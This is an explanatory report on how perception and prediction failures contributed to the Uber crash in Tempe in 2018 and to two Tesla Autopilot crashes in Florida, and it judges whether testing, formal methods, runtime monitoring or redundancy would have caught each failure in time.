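# Perception failures in automated driving crashes and what they show about assurance methods

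## How automated vehicles perceive, and what counts as catching a failure

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes under software control for part or all of a journey. To do this, the software needs an estimate of what objects are nearby, where they are and how they are moving. *Perception* is the part of the system that produces this estimate from sensor data. Since 2016, investigators in the United States have reconstructed a series of crashes in which perception, or the software that depends on it, missed or misread something in the vehicle's path, such as a pedestrian, a crossing truck or a stopped car. In the best-documented cases, the vehicle's logs show, to a tenth of a second, how the software had labelled the object and what path it predicted the object would take. With such records, one can ask whether assurance methods, which engineers use to show that a system is safe,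 would have found the fault before anyone was harmed.

### From sensor to brake

Most accounts of automated driving split the job into stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph, and a cyclist 80 metres ahead, about four seconds away, is starting to drift from the edge of the road across the lane.

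Cameras record colour and texture, which helps software tell a cyclist from a signpost and lets it read traffic lights. They estimate distance poorly, and darkness or glare degrades their images. Radar measures distance by timing the echo of radio waves, and it also measures how fast an object is approaching. It keeps working in rain, fog and snow, but its low resolution limits how finely it can classify what it detects (*Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, 2025). Lidar measures distance in the same way, using laser pulses. It produces a precise three-dimensional map of points and does not need daylight, but it costs more.

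Combining these sources is called sensor fusion. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of pairing radar with a camera. Radar measures position accurately along the line of travel and slightly less accurately across it, while a camera measures sideways position well and range poorly. The number of sensors varies widely between vehicles. The Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in 2018 with its own experimental driving system had one roof lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars reaching up to 180 metres and ten cameras, according to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator. The Ford Mustang Mach-E, a car sold to the public, used five radars and one forward-facing camera to monitor the road. At 45 mph, a car takes five seconds to travel 100 metres, so on a clear road the sensors can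 leave a fair amount of time for the steps that follow detection.

To perceive a cyclist, the software starts with detection, registering that something occupies a patch of space. Classification then gives that object a label. Uber's system had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", which meant unknown. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, distinguish two possible errors. In a mis-detection, the system fails to report the object; in a mis-classification, it reports the object under the wrong label. They also use "failure" for cases where the code runs as written but gives a wrong answer, such as when a car misses an obstacle even though every component is working.

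Tracking links each new detection to earlier detections of the same object, and the stored positions make up the object's tracking history. A single lidar detection gives a position but no speed, so the system estimates speed and heading from how the position changes.

Next the system has to estimate where the cyclist will go. Uber's software used an object's label to assign it a presumed goal, then combined that goal with the tracking history to generate several possible paths. For a bicycle in a traffic lane, the presumed goal was to travel along that lane. The drifting cyclist would therefore be assigned the goal of continuing straight ahead, and only the tracking history would show the drift. If the software loses or discounts that history, it will predict the wrong path for an object it has detected and labelled correctly.

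Planning compares the predicted path with the car's own and slows or steers if the two cross. Control turns the plan into brake pressure and steering angle. Many cars also have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when it predicts an imminent collision.

An error at any stage passes down to the next, so detection alone is not enough. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before. Some systems merge the stages into one learned network that maps sensor data straight to driving commands. Kapse notes that errors are then much harder to trace. This is a problem for crash investigators as well as designers.

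### Who is supposed to be driving

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels, and US regulators use its scale. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car controls steering and speed together, while the driver must stay fully engaged and take over when needed. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot are Level 2 systems. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task. A Level 3 system may still prompt a human to take back control. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

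Test vehicles usually have somebody behind the wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) treats a prototype as an ADS if its mature form is meant to be one, whether or not a safety operator is present. The Uber car was an ADS by that definition.

A perception failure means different things at different levels of automation. The SAE standard accepts that a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events, as the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) stresses in its account of two BlueCruise crashes. A Level 2 car that runs into a stopped vehicle may therefore have performed about as well as its makers expected, and its driver has also failed to prevent the crash. A driverless robotaxi has no driver to make up for what the software misses.

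### Who investigates, and what they produce

The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash and issues recommendations, which it cannot enforce. It does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Its technical reports are the most detailed available to the public, though much of their source material comes from the companies under investigation. In the Tempe investigation, Uber supplied the summary of events and a playback of the sensor data, and people from Uber and Volvo were members of the NTSB's vehicle automation group.

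NHTSA asks a different question, whether a vehicle has a safety defect that warrants a recall, so it looks for patterns across many vehicles. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives a target of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for an engineering analysis. To help find possible defects, an NHTSA order requires companies to report serious crashes within five days if the automation was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Those reports contain only basic information. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), which keeps the order in its current form, describes it as an early-warning mechanism. NHTSA may also keep investigating after a recall. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reported that in November 2026 the agency was investigating whether Waymo's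 robotaxis were still running the stop signs on school buses after a 2025 software recall.

Companies sometimes commission their own investigations. After one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical root cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs the crash largely from their findings. But the published technical analysis is heavily redacted, so it can be accurate and still omit the details engineers most want. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, also remarked that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

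### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a real hazard that the system does not report or act on. A false alarm is a warning or a braking command when there is no hazard. Designers would like fewer of both, but perception yields evidence of varying strength, and someone has to choose how strong that evidence must be before the car brakes.

Suppose the software gives each object ahead a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a real obstacle. Stopped cars mostly score high and bridge supports mostly score low, but an unlit car at night and an awkwardly placed bridge support might both score 0.6. With a braking threshold of 0.7, the vehicle hits the unlit car, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it brake hard for both. Moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely. A better sensor, an additional sensor or a longer look can reduce both errors, but the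 vehicle travels 20 metres during each extra second of looking at 45 mph.

The rarity of real obstacles makes this worse. If a car passed 10,000 signs, bridges and parked vehicles for every vehicle stopped in its lane, and its software mistook one in a thousand of those harmless objects for an obstacle, it would brake ten times for nothing for each real obstacle it met. These figures are invented, but needless braking is a real danger because a sudden stop on a busy highway can cause a crash.

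Manufacturers have responded by accepting some misses. Radar is prone to false detections of static objects because overpasses and bridge abutments interfere with the signal. The NTSB explains that manufacturers may therefore delay or refuse emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected. Ford's system also required more certainty to brake than to sound a warning, which makes sense because a needless chime does less harm than a needless emergency stop. Uber's engineers were also worried about needless braking, so they made the software hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator could take over. A miss in a crash log may therefore result from a design decision that worked as intended.

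### Four assurance methods

Testing means running the system on public roads, on a closed track or in simulation and observing what it does. Developers can let it accumulate miles or put it through chosen scenarios. Antonante and colleagues note that proving safety through mileage alone would take billions of miles, and that nobody can list every scenario in advance.

Formal methods use mathematics to prove or check that a system meets its specification, a written statement of what the system must do. They have worked well for decision-making and control, where engineers can state the requirements exactly. Perception is harder because the proof would need a mathematical model of the physical world as the sensors detect it.

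Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag inputs unlike a learned model's training data, such as a vehicle type absent from the training images. It is one form of runtime monitor, software that checks the system while it drives. Another form compares outputs that ought to agree, such as the obstacles that the camera and the lidar each detect.

Redundancy means having a second sensor, system or person able to prevent harm when the first fails. An attentive driver provides redundancy, as does an emergency braking function that runs independently of the main driving software. A backup is less useful if it fails in the same circumstances as the thing it backs up.

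### What counts as catching a failure

Once a crash has happened, anybody can describe a test that would have exposed the fault. Uber replayed the Tempe sensor data through its software of September 2018 and reported that the new version classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The replay is decent evidence that Uber could fix the fault. It tells us nothing about whether Uber would have run such a scenario before March 2018, or failed the software for its behaviour if it had. A fair verdict on a method needs something stricter. A method would have caught a failure only if:

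1. it would have examined the relevant situation;
2. it had a criterion which the system's behaviour violated; and
3. its result would have come in time and been acted on, either before deployment or before the last useful moment to brake.

The relevant situation includes the conditions that caused the failure. A track test of a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 25 mph does not cover the same approach at 70 mph in the dark, even though both are called stopped-vehicle tests.

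A criterion is the rule that determines whether an observation counts as a failure. For example, in a simulated run, the system might alternate between labelling a pedestrian "vehicle" and "bicycle" for three seconds, and the pedestrian might happen to get clear of the car. If the only criterion is that the car must not hit anything, the run passes and nobody reviews the labelling errors in the log.

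Tests and proofs come before release, so they count as catching a failure if their results would have led the company to fix the system or hold it back. A monitor, a backup sensor or a human driver has seconds at most to catch a failure on the road. In either case somebody or something has to act on the result, and a timely alarm doesn't prevent a crash if the driver ignores it. Where the public record is not enough to tell whether one of the three conditions was met, the verdict has to stay open.

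### The last useful moment to brake

For methods that work on the road, the deadline follows from school physics. A car at speed *v* that brakes at a constant deceleration *a* stops within a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At its original speed, the car would cover that distance in *d*/*v* seconds. Braking must therefore begin while the time to impact, meaning the time left if the car simply kept its speed, is still at least *v*/(2*a*). Any delay between the recognition of the hazard and full braking comes on top:

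$$t_{\text{last}} = \frac{v}{2a} + t_{\text{delay}}$$

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) uses the term time-to-brake for the time left until the last moment when braking can still avoid the collision, and sets it to minus infinity once braking can no longer do so.

Ignoring delays, a car travelling at 45 mph (20.1 metres per second) and braking at 7 m/s², the maximum Uber's system allowed, needs about 29 metres to stop. The last useful moment to start braking is therefore 1.4 seconds before impact. At 70 mph, the same braking needs 70 metres and 2.2 seconds, because the time increases in proportion to speed and the distance in proportion to its square. The NTSB calculated a similar case for a car at 62 mph, with stronger braking of 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up, and found that the car must start braking at least 146 feet from a stationary vehicle.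 The formula gives 1.6 seconds for that case, which corresponds to the same distance at 62 mph.

Delays can matter as much as the braking itself. Uber's software limited changes in deceleration to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. This build-up has about the same effect as a pure delay of 0.7 seconds. Together with the one-second hold on emergency braking, it moves the last useful moment for catching a failure at 45 mph from 1.4 seconds before impact to roughly 3.1 seconds.

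All of this assumes that the obstacle stays in the path. A person walking across the lane may get clear if the car arrives half a second later, so gentler or later braking can sometimes be enough. Braking that starts too late to avoid a collision does not count as catching the failure by the standard above, but it can still make the collision less deadly. If a car travelling at 45 mph brakes fully from 20 metres away, a distance it would otherwise cover in one second, it hits the obstacle at about 25 mph. For rear-end collisions, the NTSB cites a study that estimated the probability of serious or fatal injury at about 76% in a 74 mph impact and below 1% in a 39 mph impact.

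## Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian detected but never predicted to cross

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The SUV was heading north in the right-hand lane, on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, and hit her at 39 mph. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, but she spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down.

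The car's radar and lidar, which do not need streetlights, registered Herzberg about six seconds before impact, according to preliminary findings reported by Fortune (2018). The software then labelled her an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle. The NTSB's final investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), changed the order of the labels and some of the times but confirmed the early detection. Some early reports had assumed that the car failed to detect her. In the dashcam footage, she emerges from the dark only about two seconds before impact. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018), a paper from that May, treated the missed detection as fact and ran object-recognition software on the footage to see whether it could find her sooner. According to the NTSB report, investigators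 who went to the site at the same hour a few days after the crash found much better visibility than the video suggested.

### The recorded timeline

Investigators built the timeline from data and a sensor playback that Uber supplied. The table below follows the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, with speeds from the final report. The log has a new entry only when the label or the predicted path changed, so each state lasted until the next row.

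| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the SUV's path | Estimated the object's speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the SUV's path | Treated it as a new object with no history and no known speed |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the SUV's path | Started again without a history |
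| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the SUV | No avoiding action |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating (lidar) | Static and along the left lane, alternating | Dropped the history at each change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not in the SUV's path | Dropped the history again |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | No avoiding action |
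| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static; partly in the SUV's path | Planned to steer around it on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the SUV's own lane; fully in its path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the SUV's own lane; fully in its path | Ended the hold, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the system off, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The speeds in the table fall slightly towards the end because, 3.6 seconds before impact, the system had planned to slow down for a right turn at the next intersection, not because it was responding to Herzberg.

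The system never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the road, although her movement was simple. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the median curb and the SUV was 350 feet away. The road there is 51 feet wide, including a 13.6-foot right-hand lane and a 4-foot bicycle lane at the far side, so the right-hand lane began about 33 feet from the median. She covered the roughly 30 feet to the middle of that lane in 5.6 seconds, a brisk walk of about 1.6 metres per second. A straight line through her successive positions would have led into the SUV's lane.

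### How the software predicted her path

The system based its predictions on an object's tracking history and its presumed goal, which depended on its label. When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and in effect treated it as a new object. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and each switch restarted the pedestrian's tracking history. When the label changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, the new prediction used none of the three seconds of tracking data the sensors had already provided.

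The system had already lost some information in the handover from radar to lidar. The radar estimated the pedestrian's speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object whose speed it could not determine. The NTSB describes a priority scheme that favoured some tracking methods over others and took account of how recent an observation was, but it does not explain exactly why the radar's estimate was lost. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on conflicting goals in automated vehicles, attributes much of the problem to sensors that disagreed about whether a pedestrian was in front of the car. That may be true of this first handover, but the log lists the lidar as the source of every later label, so most of the instability came from lidar-based labels changing over time, while no sensor reported a fault.

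The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as static at their latest position and ignored them unless that position was directly in the SUV's path. This is reasonable for a traffic cone or a box that has fallen off a truck, but it works badly for a person, who can move into the lane within a second.

By 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg had stepped partly into the SUV's lane, and the system had relabelled her "other", so it treated her as stationary. It planned to pass on her right, but she was walking from left to right, so the plan would have taken the SUV towards where she was heading. Within 0.3 seconds the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

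The system assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of traveling along their lane with the traffic. This is a good guess for most cars and cyclists, but when applied to Herzberg, who was crossing the left lane, it led the system to predict that she would stay in that lane and out of the SUV's path.

The lost history does not seem to explain the whole failure. In the log, the label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact. The software could use the positions it stored during that second, when the pedestrian would have moved about 1.6 metres sideways at her average pace, yet it still predicted a path straight along the left lane. It seems to have given the presumed goal more weight than her motion, at least over so short a period. The NTSB warns that path prediction depended on many more factors than its table lists, and the public record does not give the weight of each. Still,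 if the system had kept the whole history, it would have had three seconds or more of steady sideways movement to weigh against the goal.

### The crosswalk assumption

Uber's system could label a person a pedestrian anywhere on the road, but it assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still use the person's observed speed and direction to predict a crossing, provided that the label stayed the same. The popular summary of the crash, that Uber's car did not expect jaywalkers, is true of the design but leaves out this ability.

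The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so its rule about pedestrians' goals never applied to her directly. The NTSB at one point attributes this failure to her crossing away from a crosswalk, but its more detailed description of the software shows no way for her location to have affected the label. Elsewhere in the report, it gives an account that fits the log better, with three separate reasons for the wrong prediction: the system could not identify her correctly, it discarded the history of objects whose labels changed, and it had no way to assign the goal of jaywalking.

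The missing goal was still a serious gap. Even if the system had sometimes labelled her correctly, it would have had no default expectation that she might cross, and each change of label would have removed the motion data it needed to predict her path without one. The gap was also foreseeable. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians during automated driving, and the company trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies.

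### One second of action suppression

Uber's system limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s² per second. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking beyond these limits.

When the system detected an emergency, it held back the planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system checked the hazard and calculated another path, or the operator took control. If the hazard was still there afterward, the system could brake up to its limits, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

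Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the hold because it was worried about false alarms. KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, quoted a similar reason from the preliminary report for leaving emergency braking off under computer control, which was to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". The NTSB accepted that a short suppression could be technically reasonable. It objected mainly to combining the hold with a design that did not brake for a crash that was already unavoidable.

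The system treated a situation as an emergency only if its permitted braking was already insufficient to stop the car in time. If the obstacle stayed in the path, the car would be even less able to stop after the one-second hold. The system could therefore use its permitted braking after the hold only if something had changed, for example if the object had moved or the first estimate had been too pessimistic. If a person remained in front of the car, the likely result was an alert and a gentle slowdown.

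This left the operator as the main protection. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber expected the operator to recognise the danger herself and intervene, but the system gave her no signal when the hold began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) analysed who was responsible for which safety task at Tempe. They argue that the late warning shifted risk onto the operator, and that an earlier one would have given her more time and made up for some of the inattention that reliable automation tends to produce.

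### What braking could have done in the last 1.2 seconds

A rough calculation can show how much the hold and the limits mattered once the system had recognised the emergency. The SUV was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.22 metres per second, 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had kept that speed, it would have had 19.22 × 1.2 = 23.07 metres to go. The calculation also assumes a level road, no delay in the computer or the brakes, and a pedestrian who stays at the point of impact.

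With the full 7 m/s² available at once, the impact speed would have been

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2ad} = \sqrt{19.22^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 23.07} \approx 6.8 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 15 mph. But the system could not apply 7 m/s² at once. Its jerk limit meant that the deceleration after *t* seconds was at most 5*t*, which gives

$$v(t) = 19.22 - 2.5t^2, \qquad x(t) = 19.22t - \tfrac{5}{6}t^3$$

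The SUV covers the 23.07 metres in 1.29 seconds and is still moving at 15.0 metres per second (34 mph) when it arrives. Its deceleration has reached only 6.5 m/s² by then, because the brakes are still building up to the permitted maximum.

The table compares these results with the actual impact. It also includes the higher jerk limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber introduced after the crash. The last column shows how much later the SUV would have reached her.

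| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Delay in arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Only the planned slowing for the turn (actual) | 39 mph | None |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 (limits at the time) | 34 mph | 0.1 s |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 (limit after the crash) | 22 mph | 0.3 s |
| 7 m/s² immediately (idealised) | 15 mph | 0.6 s |

These figures slightly overstate how much braking would have reduced the impact speed. The SUV was already slowing for its turn, so it covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. Using that distance adds one or two mph to the calculated impact speeds but hardly changes the comparison between them. At this late stage, removing only the hold would have reduced the impact speed by only about 5 mph, because the braking force built up so slowly. Once the hold had ended, braking could have made almost no difference, because even immediate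 braking at 7 m/s² from 0.2 seconds before impact would have meant a collision at about 37 mph.

The delay from braking could have mattered as much as the lower impact speed. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the car, which takes 0.4 seconds at 1.6 metres per second. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the SUV by about 0.6 seconds, or a little under half a second with the shorter distance, so she might just have made it across. With the jerk limit in force, she would have walked only a few inches farther before the SUV reached her.

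Uber chose these limits, and the SUV could brake harder than they allowed. Tempe police determined that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. At that rate it would have needed 20.5 metres to stop from 43 mph, which is less than the distance it had left, again assuming full braking from the first instant. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to build up, the SUV would have hit her at about 11 mph. The collision was therefore clearly unavoidable within the system's limits, but only marginally unavoidable with the SUV's full braking ability.

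Earlier recognition would have helped far more than any of this. If the system had predicted the crossing 2.5 seconds before impact, when it was labelling her a bicycle, the SUV would have stopped in about 42 metres under the braking limits then in place, roughly six to eight metres before reaching her. The one-second hold would not have begun, because a hazard recognised in time for permitted braking did not trigger it. At 45 mph, the latest moment for such a stop was about 2.1 seconds before impact. The 3.1 seconds in the previous section is too strict for this case because it includes the hold.

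### Unstable labels and the rules that used them

Misclassifying the pedestrian was a failure of perception. The sensors detected her for more than five seconds as she pushed a bicycle, and the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn. The "bicycle" label was at least partly right, but it implied that she would move like a cyclist in traffic.

The NTSB described object identification as a challenging task for any automated driving system and expected a system still in development to make such errors. It criticized Uber for not managing their consequences.

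The software's prediction rules turned uncertainty about what Herzberg was into a definite but wrong prediction of her path. A wrong label does not have to cause a wrong prediction. If the software had kept classifying her as a vehicle but had retained her past positions and given them enough weight, it would have tracked a vehicle moving sideways across the road at walking pace, which is enough to predict a collision. Nor was a stable label sufficient by itself, because the software classified her steadily as a bicycle for one second and still did not predict her path correctly.

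The braking rules then removed most of the remaining chance to avoid or soften the collision. They did not cause the late recognition, and with 1.2 seconds left, even good rules could probably have achieved only a slower impact or a narrow escape. But they suited a system that recognises real hazards early and whose hard-braking commands are mostly mistaken, whereas at Tempe the system recognised a real hazard late.

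It is hard to say how much the labels and the prediction rules each contributed to the failure. Uber later replayed the sensor data through newer software, but that software both used different prediction rules and classified the pedestrian correctly, so the replay doesn't separate the two effects. Running the original labels through the new rules would have helped separate them, but the NTSB's account includes no such test.

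### Probable cause and the organisation behind the test

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works). It traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also found that Herzberg contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and that the Arizona transportation department contributed by not overseeing testing sufficiently.

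The NTSB's statement of probable cause doesn't mention the software's rules. The agency dealt with them under risk assessment and in its separate findings. It found that Uber did not adequately manage the risk that its system would misclassify a pedestrian crossing midblock and mispredict her path. It also found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous. On this reasoning, a prototype will fail, so its safety in traffic depends on the protections around it. In an added statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called the crash predictable and avoidable.

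Those protections were weak. The Uber division that ran the tests had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did the safety manager's job. Macrae notes that new software could go onto public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests, and that staff had no power to halt testing over a safety concern. Ryan and colleagues think the weak risk analysis was possibly not voluntary, given the pressure to deliver and fears for the organisation's survival. Arizona did little to compensate, since it did not require developers to apply for permission to test. Its main condition was that someone, inside the vehicle or elsewhere, could direct the vehicle's movement if necessary.

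The operator bore most of the legal consequences and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test who is liable in such cases.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state a week later. When Uber resumed testing on December 20, 2018, its cars drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. Uber had changed nearly every software rule described above. The system now kept an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross the road.

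Uber phased out action suppression gradually, first shortening the suppression period and watching for side effects. The new system braked in an emergency even if it could only reduce the severity of the crash. A jerk limit of 20 m/s² per second let it reach its maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. Uber also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking could stay on.

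The company told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the hold. This is encouraging but covers an easy case. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph, so at the lower speed the software can wait for an object to come much closer, and collect better evidence, before it has to brake. Testing on the Pittsburgh loop could not show whether the new rules would have caused needless stops at the speed of the Tempe crash.

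Uber also put a second operator back in each car, set up an independent safety department and began building a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building that system. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving division, and the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation as closed on April 26, 2024. It gives no closing date for the two recommendations that NHTSA require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads and that NHTSA evaluate those assessments.

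## Williston and Delray Beach: Teslas that did not brake for crossing trucks

In two fatal crashes in Florida, in May 2016 and March 2019, a Tesla running the Level 2 system Autopilot drove without braking under a tractor-trailer that was crossing the highway. There is less public evidence than for the Tempe crash, in which Uber's software detected a pedestrian for more than five seconds but predicted the wrong path for her. No table of labels and predicted paths exists for either Florida crash, and most of what investigators learned about the software came from Tesla. The records still help separate the question of whether the car recognised the truck from the question of whether Tesla had ever required it to brake for one.

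### The two collisions

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Model S east on US-27A, a four-lane divided highway near Williston. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes towards a side road. The car hit the trailer's right side and passed underneath it, and the impact tore off the car's roof. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the weather was clear and the road was straight and dry. From the last crest before the intersection, the two drivers had a line of sight of 1,132 feet, which the Tesla would take 10.4 seconds to cover at its speed.

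Jeremy Banner was driving a Model 3 south on US 441 in Delray Beach at 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019. A truck leaving a farm driveway on his right slowed at the stop sign but did not stop, and began to cross his lanes to turn north. As in Williston, the car went under the trailer and lost its roof. The table draws mainly on the 2017 report and the NTSB's summary of the Delray Beach investigation, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The braking times come from the formula in the first section, assuming deceleration of 7 m/s² and no delays.

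| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Car and speed | 2015 Model S, 74 mph | 2018 Model 3, 69 mph |
| Truck's movement | Turning left from the opposite direction | Crossing from the right at about 11 mph |
| Autosteer switched on | About 6 minutes before impact | About 10 seconds before impact |
| Last useful moment to brake | 2.4 seconds before impact | 2.2 seconds before impact |
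| Distance travelled after impact | 910 feet | 1,680 feet |

The driver at Williston had plenty of time to react. NHTSA's reconstruction found that the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds before the crash.

The Delray Beach crash allowed less time to react. The car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint. If that point was about 45 feet behind the truck's front bumper, as at Williston, and the truck held a steady 11 mph, the front of the truck crossed the middle of the Tesla's lane about 2.8 seconds before impact. A system that responded only once the truck was squarely in front of the car would have had roughly 0.6 seconds to recognise it and build up braking force. To have more time, the software would have had to predict the crossing while the truck was still leaving the driveway.

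### What the Williston car recorded

The Model S monitored the road ahead with one camera and one radar. The EyeQ3, an image-processing chip from the supplier Mobileye, classified objects in the camera's images. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of its defect investigation, explains that these classifications were based on a large dataset of images showing the rear ends of vehicles. An unusual shape could delay or prevent classification. Automatic emergency braking also required both the camera and the radar to detect an obstacle, so it would not activate if either sensor missed it.

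Tesla extracted the car's data for the NTSB, which had no independent tool for reading it. On the final trip, the cruise control detected a vehicle ahead seven times, but not in the last 95 seconds. The data contained no sign that the system identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The car gave no collision warning, although both the warning and the emergency braking were switched on. Investigators recovered camera images, but these came from an earlier, unrelated event, so nobody outside the company could check what the camera had recorded of the trailer.

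The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck crossing the car's path". The data support the claim that the system did not identify the truck. The evidence that it was not designed to do so came from Tesla's own account and from NHTSA.

### NHTSA's inquiry into crossing traffic

On June 28, 2016, NHTSA opened its investigation into whether emergency braking and Autopilot worked as designed in 43,781 Model S and Model X cars. In its answers to the agency, Tesla described a system for detecting slow, decelerating and stopped vehicles "moving in the same general direction" as the car. It said it had validated emergency braking for front-to-rear collisions. The public copy blanks out the answers about how the software recognised objects and judged collision risk at intersections.

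Other carmakers' systems had the same limitation. A research project sponsored by NHTSA had tried automatic braking against crossing vehicles and reported in 2011 that systems usually recognised the target "very late or not at all" because it spent too little time in the sensors' field of view. The researchers also found such crashes hard to predict, and hard to brake for without causing more false alarms. For its 2016 inquiry, NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several large suppliers whether this had changed. None said that its emergency braking, up to the 2016 model year, was designed for crossing traffic.

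NHTSA also tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both avoided most of the rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy car that crossed their path or turned left in front of them.

In January 2017 NHTSA closed the investigation without identifying a defect, though it noted that this was not a finding that no defect existed. It had found no incident in which the systems failed to perform as designed, and it judged that this generation of technology could not be expected to brake for crossing vehicles. That is a fair description of the industry in 2016, but it is a weak safety finding, because a car that nobody requires to brake for a crossing truck can hit one and still perform as designed. The NTSB (2021) criticised the inquiry for not thoroughly examining how drivers misused Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for.

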